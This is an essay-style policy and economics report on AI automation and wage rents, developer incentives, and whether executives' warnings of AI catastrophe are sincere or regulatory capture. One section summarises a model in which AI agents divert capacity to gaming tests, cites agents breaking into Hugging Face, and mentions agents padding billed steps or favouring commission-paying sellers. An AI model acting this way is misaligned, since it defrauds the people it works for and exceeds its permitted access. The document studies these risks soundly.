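The extra $6 is economic rent. A union contract or a licensing rule might keep the wage that high, or the firm might pay it to discourage people from quitting. Eliminating the $6 would save the firm money, as cutting any other cost would, but it would save society no resources because the $6 is a transfer from the firm to the worker.

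*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) sets out the model behind this reasoning. The example relies on the model's assumption that the $6 is rent. If the $6 instead compensates for danger or discomfort, the worker loses nothing by moving to a safer job at $14, and the machine saves society $1. The example also relies on the assumption that the wage cannot adjust. If the worker could offer to stay for $18, the firm would keep the worker rather than spend $19 on a machine.

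The model also assumes that displaced workers find other jobs. A worker who stayed unemployed would produce nothing, so society would lose the full $19 an hour, less any value the worker placed on the free time.

The example assumes that the machine's price equals the cost of supplying it, which is the assumption that fits AI least well. If a developer charged $19 an hour for an agent that cost $9 an hour to run, the other $10 would be profit, and replacing the worker would raise total income by $5 an hour, although the worker would still lose $6. If investors were subsidising the price instead, the waste would be greater than in the example.

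Acemoglu and Restrepo used US data from 1980 to 2016 to look for signs that automation targets jobs with rents, meaning jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Among groups of workers exposed to automation, it hurt wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group, where the loss of such jobs would show up. They estimate that the displaced workers had been earning about 35 per cent more than they could elsewhere. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but the wasteful replacement of these workers cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the gain.

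With a 35 per cent premium, the worker who could earn $14 elsewhere would earn $18.90, so the firm would not buy the $19 machine. The invented example is therefore somewhat more extreme than the average case. The estimates also come from industrial robots and office software, and today's AI may save more per task.

Rents in wages affect which tools developers invent as well as which ones firms buy. If a worker earns $20 an hour but would produce only $14 an hour elsewhere, the $6 difference is a rent. A developer can charge almost $20 an hour for a tool that replaces this worker, although the labour it frees is worth only $14. A firm that buys a tool for using more such workers has to pay each of them $20, although society gives up only $14 of other output. The rent therefore acts like a subsidy for replacing these workers and a tax on employing them.

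### What customers pay developers to build

Acemoglu and colleagues think that buyers and developers both favour automation. Managers may automate to depend less on a union or on employees with rare knowledge, even when automation lowers productivity. Developers already know how to sell automation to large businesses, and many also hold the ideal of building systems that outperform people. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book by Acemoglu and Johnson, describes how this ideal came to dominate the field and affects what researchers build.

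Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much work on AI goes into replacing people, and that they rely on anecdotes. Company accounts do not show this either, because a law firm pays the same for a model whether it replaces a paralegal or lets the paralegal take on harder cases. By June 2024 almost 80 per cent of US patent examiners had used AI search tools. Whether those tools assist or replace examiners depends on whether the patent office uses the saved hours for more thorough examinations or hires fewer people.

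The same kind of software can help workers or control them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a software assistant that guides cleaners through their work and helps them learn, and compare it with Flex, the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what the employer wants from it. If so, a policy aimed at developers would miss much of the problem.

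How a developer charges also affects its incentives. A developer that sells advertising can show more advertisements to a person who chats for twenty minutes than to one who gets a complete answer in one. A flat subscription gives the opposite incentive, because long conversations cost the developer money and bring in no extra revenue. A developer that bills by the token earns more when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) takes more steps than it needs. An agent that shops for its user might favour sellers that pay a commission. Competition limits these problems, since a developer that padded its bills would lose customers to a cheaper rival, but it works less well when customers cannot tell whether a high bill comes from padding or from a hard problem.

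Some useful work has no obvious customer. A developer whose AI helps design a drug for late-stage cancer can share in the drug's high price. If the same AI helped a city find contaminated wells, it might prevent more illness, but most of the people who stayed healthy would never know the developer had helped them.

Buyers often reward useful products, which is the usual reply to this argument. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a voice chatbot to its app so that couriers with hearing impairments could call customers. Their customer reviews had been worse than other couriers', and according to Acemoglu and colleagues the tool closed the gap. Profit worked well here because the platform paid for the tool and also gained from better deliveries. It is less reliable when employers choose tools that affect their workers, or when advertisers pay for a service that someone else uses.

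The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can sort technologies into those that help workers and those that don't. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, he points out that teaching gives more people skills that used to be scarce, which lowers the pay of those who already had them, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. An AI tool for teachers might make good teachers more valuable or let less skilled people replace them, and it is hard to know in advance which will happen. Gans thinks advocates should first identify something the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. The $20 worker is one example, since the firm ignores the lost $6, but that argument applies only to jobs that pay rents and doesn't show that AI in general replaces too many people.

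### Influence on academic research

Universities could take up useful work that does not pay, but firms may steer academic research too. Few universities own enough chips for frontier experiments, so a professor who needs donated compute has a reason to propose something the donor will like. Grants from firms have a similar effect, and students who hope to work for a developer learn the skills developers hire for. The questions that interest firms therefore attract more people and equipment, even if nobody suppresses a result.

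Researchers' own tastes could produce the same pattern. Acemoglu notes that many of them most admire programs that match humans at a task, an ambition that goes back to Alan Turing and predates today's developers. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also points to publication norms, leaderboards and benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. A benchmark that tests a model working alone doesn't measure how much it helps a person do the job better.

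The critics have also received industry money. Acemoglu and Restrepo thanked Google, Microsoft and IBM for financial support in 2019. Autor has had research support from a Google fellowship programme, and Restrepo joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025. All three still argue that automation can go too far, so such support does not reliably lead researchers to agree with the funder. It may still influence which questions other researchers study. A good test would compare projects that received a firm's money or compute with similar projects that did not.

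### Losses from AI that misbehaves

A firm that hands work to an AI agent may not get the work it wanted. A coding agent, for example, might spend its computing time on passing a test without solving the problem. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026), Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, models how far market prices discourage such behavior.

Each firm in the model has AI capacity A. Its agent diverts an amount b to something the owner does not want, such as gaming the test, and uses the rest for production. The agent cares about the firm's profit, but also about the score it gets from diversion. It chooses b to maximise

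m × profit(A − b) + score(b),

where m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after a possible disaster that hits every firm. If that disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would destroy a fifth of everyone's income, m is 0.98. The chance rises with the total capacity that all agents divert. Pinter cites the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reminder that one firm's agents can harm another firm.

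A firm that owns an AI agent considers the profit it loses when the agent diverts capacity from useful work, and the harm it would suffer in a disaster that affects all firms. It ignores its own contribution to the chance of that disaster, which is tiny, though the firms' combined contribution is large. It also ignores its effect on other firms' agents. When firms install more AI, they hire more workers to go with it and bid up wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable at every firm, so agents divert more capacity.

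The same mechanism can restrain agents. If many of them divert capacity from useful work, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers, so wages fall. An extra unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which gives an agent that cares about profit a reason to do it. The danger of a common disaster weakens this restraint, because the disaster would destroy profits but not affect the agent's score. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent. When everyone expects a disaster, agents have little reason to pursue profit, so they divert more capacity, which makes the disaster likely.

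In the model with one industry, profit leads firms to install too much AI as long as this feedback is not too strong. Moving some of their spending from AI capacity to verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder, would make people better off. Adding verification without cutting capacity might not help, because it raises useful production and therefore wages, which partly restores the incentive to divert. Without the danger of a common disaster, firms would even verify slightly too much, so the model does not imply that profit always leads them to check AI too little.

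The restraint depends on the strong assumption that agents value profit. Wages would have no effect on an agent that cared only about its score. But the model also leaves out ordinary market discipline, because firms in the model cannot switch to a developer whose agents behave better. Pinter suggests adding that option in future work.

Nobody has measured how much capacity agents divert, so Pinter asked four language models for twelve sets of estimates. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity and that the chance of a common disaster is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent a year. These are guesses from the kind of system under study, so they mainly show what Pinter's model would predict if the problem were small.

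### Whether automation pays for new work

Many people who accept that automation displaces workers expect the gains to pay for new kinds of work later. There is some historical support for this. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Computers took over work from clerks, but they also created jobs for data scientists, of whom the United States had 246,000 in 2024.

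In the task model, though, automation and new tasks are separate innovations, so more of one does not guarantee more of the other. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate from US industry data that displacement was stronger, and the creation of new tasks considerably weaker, in the three decades before their 2019 paper than in the decades before that. They later estimated that 36 years of automation produced a net productivity gain of at most 1.3 per cent, which would leave little extra income to fund new work.

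AI might do better because its price has fallen so fast. If a machine costs $19 an hour and the worker it replaces can earn $14 elsewhere, the replacement wastes $5 an hour. Society gains once the machine costs less than $14, and gains a lot if it is very cheap. But AI may also take over the $14 job. If the worker's best remaining option pays $8, a machine that costs $12 wastes $4 an hour. Rapid progress lowers both the cost of the machine and the pay the worker can get elsewhere, so whether society gains depends on which falls faster.

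### Whether governments would choose better

A government that wants to change the direction of AI has to know which direction is better. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for a government to know this. According to the post, those effects depend on millions of business decisions that no plan made in Washington can control.

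Acemoglu accepts much of this objection. He cites evidence that recent Chinese industrial policy has not made firms more productive, and that the US Defense Department's traditional research contracts have become less effective, while its more open-ended support produced more successful innovations. He would leave experiments to the market and correct only distortions that a government can measure, such as pollution and differences in markups.

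In the example of the $20 worker, a charge of $6 an hour on the machine would be such a correction. The firm would then automate only if the machine cost less than $14 an hour before the charge, which is exactly when society gains. The government would not have to judge any technology, but it would have to know the rent in each job, because the same charge would block useful automation where workers earned no rent.

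Pinter's model supports a similar warning. In an example with two industries, agents in the first divert 61 per cent of their capacity from useful work, while agents in the second divert only 0.25 per cent. A small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it applies to the first industry but worse off if it applies to the second, because it then reduces output that draws the first industry's agents into useful work. Charging both industries helps, but less than charging only the first.

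Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering is worth more where safety nets work badly, since people who lose their jobs there get little help. They judge an innovation partly by whether it complements labour and by the incomes of the workers it affects. In a 2020 draft, they gave intelligent assistants that make people more productive as an example of a labour-friendly innovation. As technology lowers the value of labour, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but beyond some point it becomes less so and the best policy relies more on redistribution. Any steering that remains should then aim less at making workers productive and more at human well-being.

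## The case that warnings of catastrophe protect the largest firms

A rule that slows or redirects AI also changes which firms can afford to build it, so some critics distrust AI executives who warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the accusation that these warnings are self-serving, but identifies three common versions of it: the warnings advertise the product, distract from present harms, or win rules that shut out competitors. Critics also accuse the firms of seeking permission to stop competing, and of using rivalry with China to get public money and light regulation.

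### Why a firm might want regulation

Regulation can earn firms money, though they often complain about it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. He listed four things an industry might seek from a government, which can compel people as no firm can: a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products (as butter producers wanted against margarine) and help with fixing prices. Limits on entry are often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

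Later writers call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims", and his own article includes a case in which regulation favoured small firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 per cent. Small firms can have more influence in politics than in the market, so an AI law might favour them too.

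Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how a rule that enriches a few firms can win wide support. Baptists objected to drinking, so they campaigned for laws that closed bars on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. Such alliances do best when the public has a serious worry, as it did about alcohol, so the theory does not require the Baptists to be wrong or the bootleggers to invent anything. An AI executive can have both motives, since the same person may fear a catastrophe and own shares in a firm that would gain from a law meant to prevent it.

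A firm can also profit by making its rivals' work more expensive. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until a competitor gives up. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require such a loss, because a rival with higher costs cuts its output at once. They gave the example of a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises that firm's average cost.

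### Compliance costs

Suppose a law makes every developer of a general-purpose model pay for safety tests and outside auditors, which cost $15 million a year whatever the developer's size.

| | Large developer | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $30 million |
| Cost of complying | $15 million | $15 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.15% | 50% |

The start-up would probably close. Real rules have had similar but milder effects, even where they did some good. The economist Sam Peltzman, cited in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), points out that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small ones can, and that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

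But an unequal burden does not by itself make the large developer richer, because it has also lost $15 million. If it picked up all of the start-up's customers and kept 40 cents of each dollar as profit, it would gain $12 million and still be $3 million short. To come out ahead, it would need to charge about 0.03 per cent more than it could have with the start-up in the market. That is a very small increase, and the start-up might have grown into a serious rival, so the law could easily leave the large developer better off. It might not, though, if cheap open-weight models from abroad kept prices down anyway.

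*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can profit from a rule that costs it as much as its competitors, or even more. Suppose three equal firms each earn 225 before fixed costs of 200, so each keeps 25. With only two firms, competition would be weaker and each would earn 400 before fixed costs. If a new rule adds 30 to everyone's fixed costs, three firms would each lose 5, so one leaves and the other two each make 400 − 230 = 170, almost seven times their former profit. If the rule added only 20, all three firms would stay and each would keep just 5, so none of them would want the rule.

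A testing rule that raises fixed costs benefits a large developer only if it drives out a rival or deters a new one. This is unlikely for frontier models, because anyone who can spend $1 billion on training can also spend $15 million on tests. To protect the largest developers from competition, the rule would have to cost much more than that or apply to small developers that train cheaper models.

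### Licences

A licensing requirement can shut out even a rich or efficient competitor. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay published that September, argued that the rules Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading firms from start-ups.

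Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to worry about licensing. They cannot recall weights that other people have copied, so after publication they could not comply with a licence that required them to prevent misuse. Such a requirement would remove the cheapest competitors. But a licence might remove nobody if it only required certain tests before release, so whether the accusation is right depends on the licence's conditions and who sets them.

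### Permission to stop competing

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* that the developers want to escape competition with one another. Customers can switch easily, so a developer that has spent billions on a model may lose its customers as soon as a rival releases a better one, and then it has to spend billions again. Doctorow calls this a Red Queen's Race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

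If the developers agreed to stop, Doctorow argues, they would break antitrust law, and customers could still turn to Chinese open-weight models, which he estimates are only four months behind. A government that believed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was about to threaten humanity might permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models. Doctorow adds that big technology firms have avoided competition before, for example by secretly promising not to recruit one another's engineers.

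Much of this fits Anthropic's accounts, which show price cuts slowing its growth. Doctorow's claim that the firms lose money on every new customer fits less well, because Anthropic's customers pay several times what it spends on compute to serve them. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

Doctorow's argument depends on a ban on Chinese models. If American developers paused for a year while Chinese ones continued, the Americans would lose a four-month lead and the high prices that come with it. On Doctorow's own account, then, a developer that asked for a slowdown without protection from Chinese models would be acting against its interests. The details of any antitrust exemption also matter, because firms that agreed only to train new models more slowly could still compete on price.

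### Drawing attention from present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI developers with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research instead of directly fighting the evidence against smoking. Other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about enormous future dangers, which make current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small.

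The evidence is mostly a sequence of events. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning of extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could explain why politicians began to worry about new dangers, and von der Leyen may have had other reasons for wanting a weaker law. Kayser-Bril does not insist that there was a conspiracy, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how powerful the story was and kept telling it.

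Some people who have worked in the industry share the concern. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that talk of existential risk is again pushing aside present dangers, citing military AI systems that already help to kill people. This may happen if lawmakers have a fixed amount of time for AI, but if the warnings persuade them to spend more time on it, campaigns about present harms could benefit too.

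### Danger as advertising

One version of the charge is that warnings of catastrophe promote the technology, since a machine powerful enough to end civilisation could presumably also do a company's routine work. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, write that talk of existential risk can help a technology company by making its technology sound powerful, attracting investment and making jobs there seem important. Doctorow uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's sales claims but presents them as bad news.

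In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026), who writes about monopolies, accused AI executives of engineering a panic just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the firms faced fierce competition and had no clearly sustainable business. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News described a subtler use of the alarm, in which the firms presented themselves as the market's cautious leaders when they needed money. An investor could find that attractive without believing that the product was dangerous.

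The panic is an odd form of advertising, though. It grew after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Three days later, Altman called an OpenAI share sale "ill-advised" for the moment. Anthropic's share sale succeeded, but its rapid growth would have attracted investors anyway. Warnings can also frighten customers and give lawyers statements to quote in court, so they work as advertising only if they bring in more money than they cost.

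### Rivalry with China

Developers also warn that China might build the most powerful AI first. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that this warning brings American firms government support and makes any attempt to hold them accountable look harmful to the nation. Firms and their allies have used it since the mid-2010s, including against a federal data protection law and a set of antitrust reforms in 2022. More recently it has supported subsidies, public investment and limits on chip exports. OpenAI told the government that national security required broader rights to train on copyrighted work.

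Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) describes how leading developers moved from promising benefits for all humanity to talking about a contest between nations. In a 2024 newspaper article, for example, Altman both warned about China and asked for huge investment in infrastructure. Werner thinks that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely believe the winner will take everything, and shares their view that AI is too powerful to let a rival get ahead. But talking about a contest gives China a reason to hurry, and China's response then seems to confirm that there is one.

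Firms in the industry have conflicting interests here. Limits on chip exports protect American developers from Chinese competition, but Nvidia loses a large market. Nvidia has responded by encouraging other countries to build their own AI systems, or "sovereign AI", which would run on chips that Nvidia could sell them.

### Two camps with one accusation

The charge goes back at least to 2023. In March more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Other researchers replied that the letter favoured speculative risks over harms the industry was already causing. In May, two weeks after Altman's testimony, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety,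 a nonprofit, and many academics signed it too, although Kayser-Bril credits it to the firms' leaders.

Marc Andreessen soon made the same charge from the opposite political direction. He and Ben Horowitz run an investment firm that backs many start-ups, and both oppose heavy regulation of AI. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrowed Yandle's phrase. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who hoped the government would protect them from start-ups and open models.

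In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the firm, called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a technology investor who had argued in 2023 for accelerating AI, took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

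When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, both camps responded within days. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson returned to Stigler's example of the airline regulator in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, warned that rules based on fear could leave a few firms in control, according to *AI Safety or Market Control?* (Open Magazine, 2026). In the other camp, Noah wanted regulation, but not on terms set by Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

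The camps want opposite remedies. Doctorow, AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute want governments to restrain big firms and deal with present harms. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions* also proposes a publicly run AI project to compete with private ones. Sacks and Andreessen want fewer rules, and they too have a financial interest, since investors in start-ups gain when regulation is light. That does not make them wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he owns shares in an AI company should discount their objections too.

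### Where the mechanisms conflict

A firm that hopes to exclude rivals through compliance costs or licences needs strict rules. The same message can hardly bring about those rules and also help a firm avoid them by distracting lawmakers or invoking the contest with China. Lawmakers are likely to regulate AI if they believe it could kill everyone, and to leave it alone if they believe China will win unless American firms hurry. Trump has dismissed the talk of danger to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, so the China argument now works against the people giving the warnings.

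Critics can answer this problem in two ways. Bristow and colleagues suggest that a firm can ask for strict rules on very dangerous future systems to avoid rules on the products it sells today. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* suggests that technology companies ask Congress for regulation in public while fighting it through lobbying and in court. Either could happen, but then a critic cannot also claim that the law hurts the firm's rivals. A law the firm defeats won't raise their costs, and a law that covers only future systems won't affect the start-ups competing with the firm now.

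Slowing down is also in tension with beating China. Early in 2025 Amodei cited the danger of authoritarian governments gaining military dominance through AI as a reason to speed up American progress. The call to slow down came nineteen months later. A developer could pursue both goals by asking for slower progress at home, tighter limits on chip exports and a ban on Chinese models, which would be close to the scheme Doctorow describes.

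The two camps also disagree about the warnings' effects. Kayser-Bril thinks they led to weaker regulation in Europe, while Sacks thinks they led to too much regulation in American states. Both could be right because they are describing different places, though they couldn't both be right about the same law.

### What each version would have to show

| Alleged mechanism | Evidence that would support it |
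| --- | --- |
| Compliance costs | A rule that keeps some rivals out and raises the remaining firms' profits by more than it costs them |
| Licences | Conditions that exclude capable newcomers without making AI safer |
| Permission to stop competing | An agreement that lets firms limit price competition, or a slowdown combined with a ban on cheap foreign models |
| Distraction | Measures against present harms that failed because lawmakers turned to extinction instead |
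| Advertising | Investors or customers who pay more because of the warnings, by more than the warnings cost the firm |
| Rivalry with China | Money or exemptions that a firm would not have received without this argument |

Evidence of this kind would show that the warnings helped the firms, but not that they were meant to. Internal messages in which executives chose a warning for its effect on competitors would be much better evidence of intent. The media scholar David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, has little faith in the warnings but accepts that the people giving them believe what they say. Critics who mainly want to stop a bad law can accept this too, because a law can help firms whether or not they are sincere, just as Sunday closing helped bootleggers whatever the bootleggers thought about drink.

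## The case that the warnings are sincere

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks it is clearly false that AI executives warn of catastrophe for commercial gain, and gives three reasons. Experts with no ties to the big firms are just as concerned as the people who run them. The firms' leaders gave the same warnings before they had firms. And the warnings "would be incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

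### What outside researchers think

Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to get higher priority.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led this survey four times with almost identical questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 round went to about 20,000 people, everyone the researchers could reach who had published at six leading venues. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 15 per cent did. (The 1,580 answers of 2024 would be about 8 per cent of a list that long.)

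Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question. The plainest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause such an outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to this version in 2023 was 5 per cent, and that the mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Another version had a median of 10 per cent, so the 2024 result may partly reflect wording.

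Amodei has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). His estimate covers more than extinction, so it should be somewhat higher than the researchers'. "Just as concerned" may be a slight exaggeration, but many people with no AI company to promote think a catastrophe is possible.

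The low response rate matters more. If 15 per cent of researchers answer and half of those say 5 per cent or more, the survey shows only that about 7.5 per cent of everyone invited holds that view. Any broader claim depends on whether the people who ignored the invitation think like those who accepted it. AI Impacts makes the good point that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the result did not come from people drawn to the survey by fear of AI. But the number also carries less weight as expert judgement, because many of the respondents had barely considered the question.

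Some researchers object to the question itself. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that this draws attention away from more urgent problems.

An open question produced very different answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,260 researchers surveyed in mid-2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 11 per cent, and 87 per cent thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. This sample is even more selective, since the answers analysed came from about 4.3 per cent of those invited.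 The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and worry more about fraud, which is certain. Still, someone who took a one-in-ten chance of extinction seriously would probably name it first. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic describes colleagues who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Many outside researchers share the company leaders' belief that a catastrophe is possible, but in 2024 few gave it the same prominence. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

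Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, but they disagree about the risk from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton, 20 per cent for Bengio and less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun. Alexander counts Hinton and Bengio as independent and points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to warn about AI, so he is closer to the employees who resigned than to an independent researcher. Van Erven, unlike LeCun, has no company that could explain his objection.

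### Warnings from before the companies

People worried about advanced AI before anyone could make money from the worry. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, carried out in 2012 and 2013 because some people feared superintelligence while others considered it science fiction. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

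Amodei was already part of that discussion. Alexander links to a 62-page record of Amodei discussing strategy on 27 October 2013 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and the conversation shows interest more than a settled opinion. His views are clearer in an interview from July 2017, when he was an OpenAI employee working mainly on safety. He feared that companies would neglect safety in an arms race, and he hoped they could learn to cooperate.

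That year Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to the firm's executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the firm could raise more money and win. Amodei was therefore interested in coordination between developers nine years before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and at least one colleague thought such coordination would be bad for business.

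Altman also warned about AI before he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. In a blog post that February, he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

These records make it very unlikely that either man invented the danger to sell a product. But they do not show that the warnings are free of commercial motives now, since a person can hold a belief for years and then repeat it more often once it becomes useful. The early dates are also less surprising than they seem, because people who worry about AI are more likely than others to found AI companies. Someone who thinks AI will be powerful enough to destroy humanity also thinks it will be powerful enough to be worth building first or keeping out of careless hands. Founders would therefore tend to have a record of worrying even if the worry were mistaken.

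### People who gave up money

A warning alone is weak evidence of sincerity, because an executive can easily issue one without believing it. Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. A sincere executive would warn of catastrophe 90 per cent of the time, and an insincere one, who sees an advantage in it, would do so 60 per cent of the time. Hearing the warning should raise the observer's confidence that the executive is sincere from 50 to only 60 per cent, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

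Giving up a fortune to warn the public can be strong evidence of sincerity. Suppose 5 per cent of sincere employees would do it, but only 0.5 per cent of insincere ones. An observer who thought an employee was 50 per cent likely to be sincere should raise that to about 91 per cent after seeing the employee do it. These numbers are invented, but an act is strong evidence whenever someone who does not believe in the danger would be much less willing to do it.

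Alexander gives several real cases. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise in writing not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on safety, left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. The day after Coxon resigned, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

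People who resign can gain attention, a new career and the respect of friends, so their sacrifice may be smaller than the lost equity suggests. Their sincerity is also weak evidence about the executives they leave behind. Coxon's accusations against Anthropic, for example, give little reason to think that Amodei is sincere.

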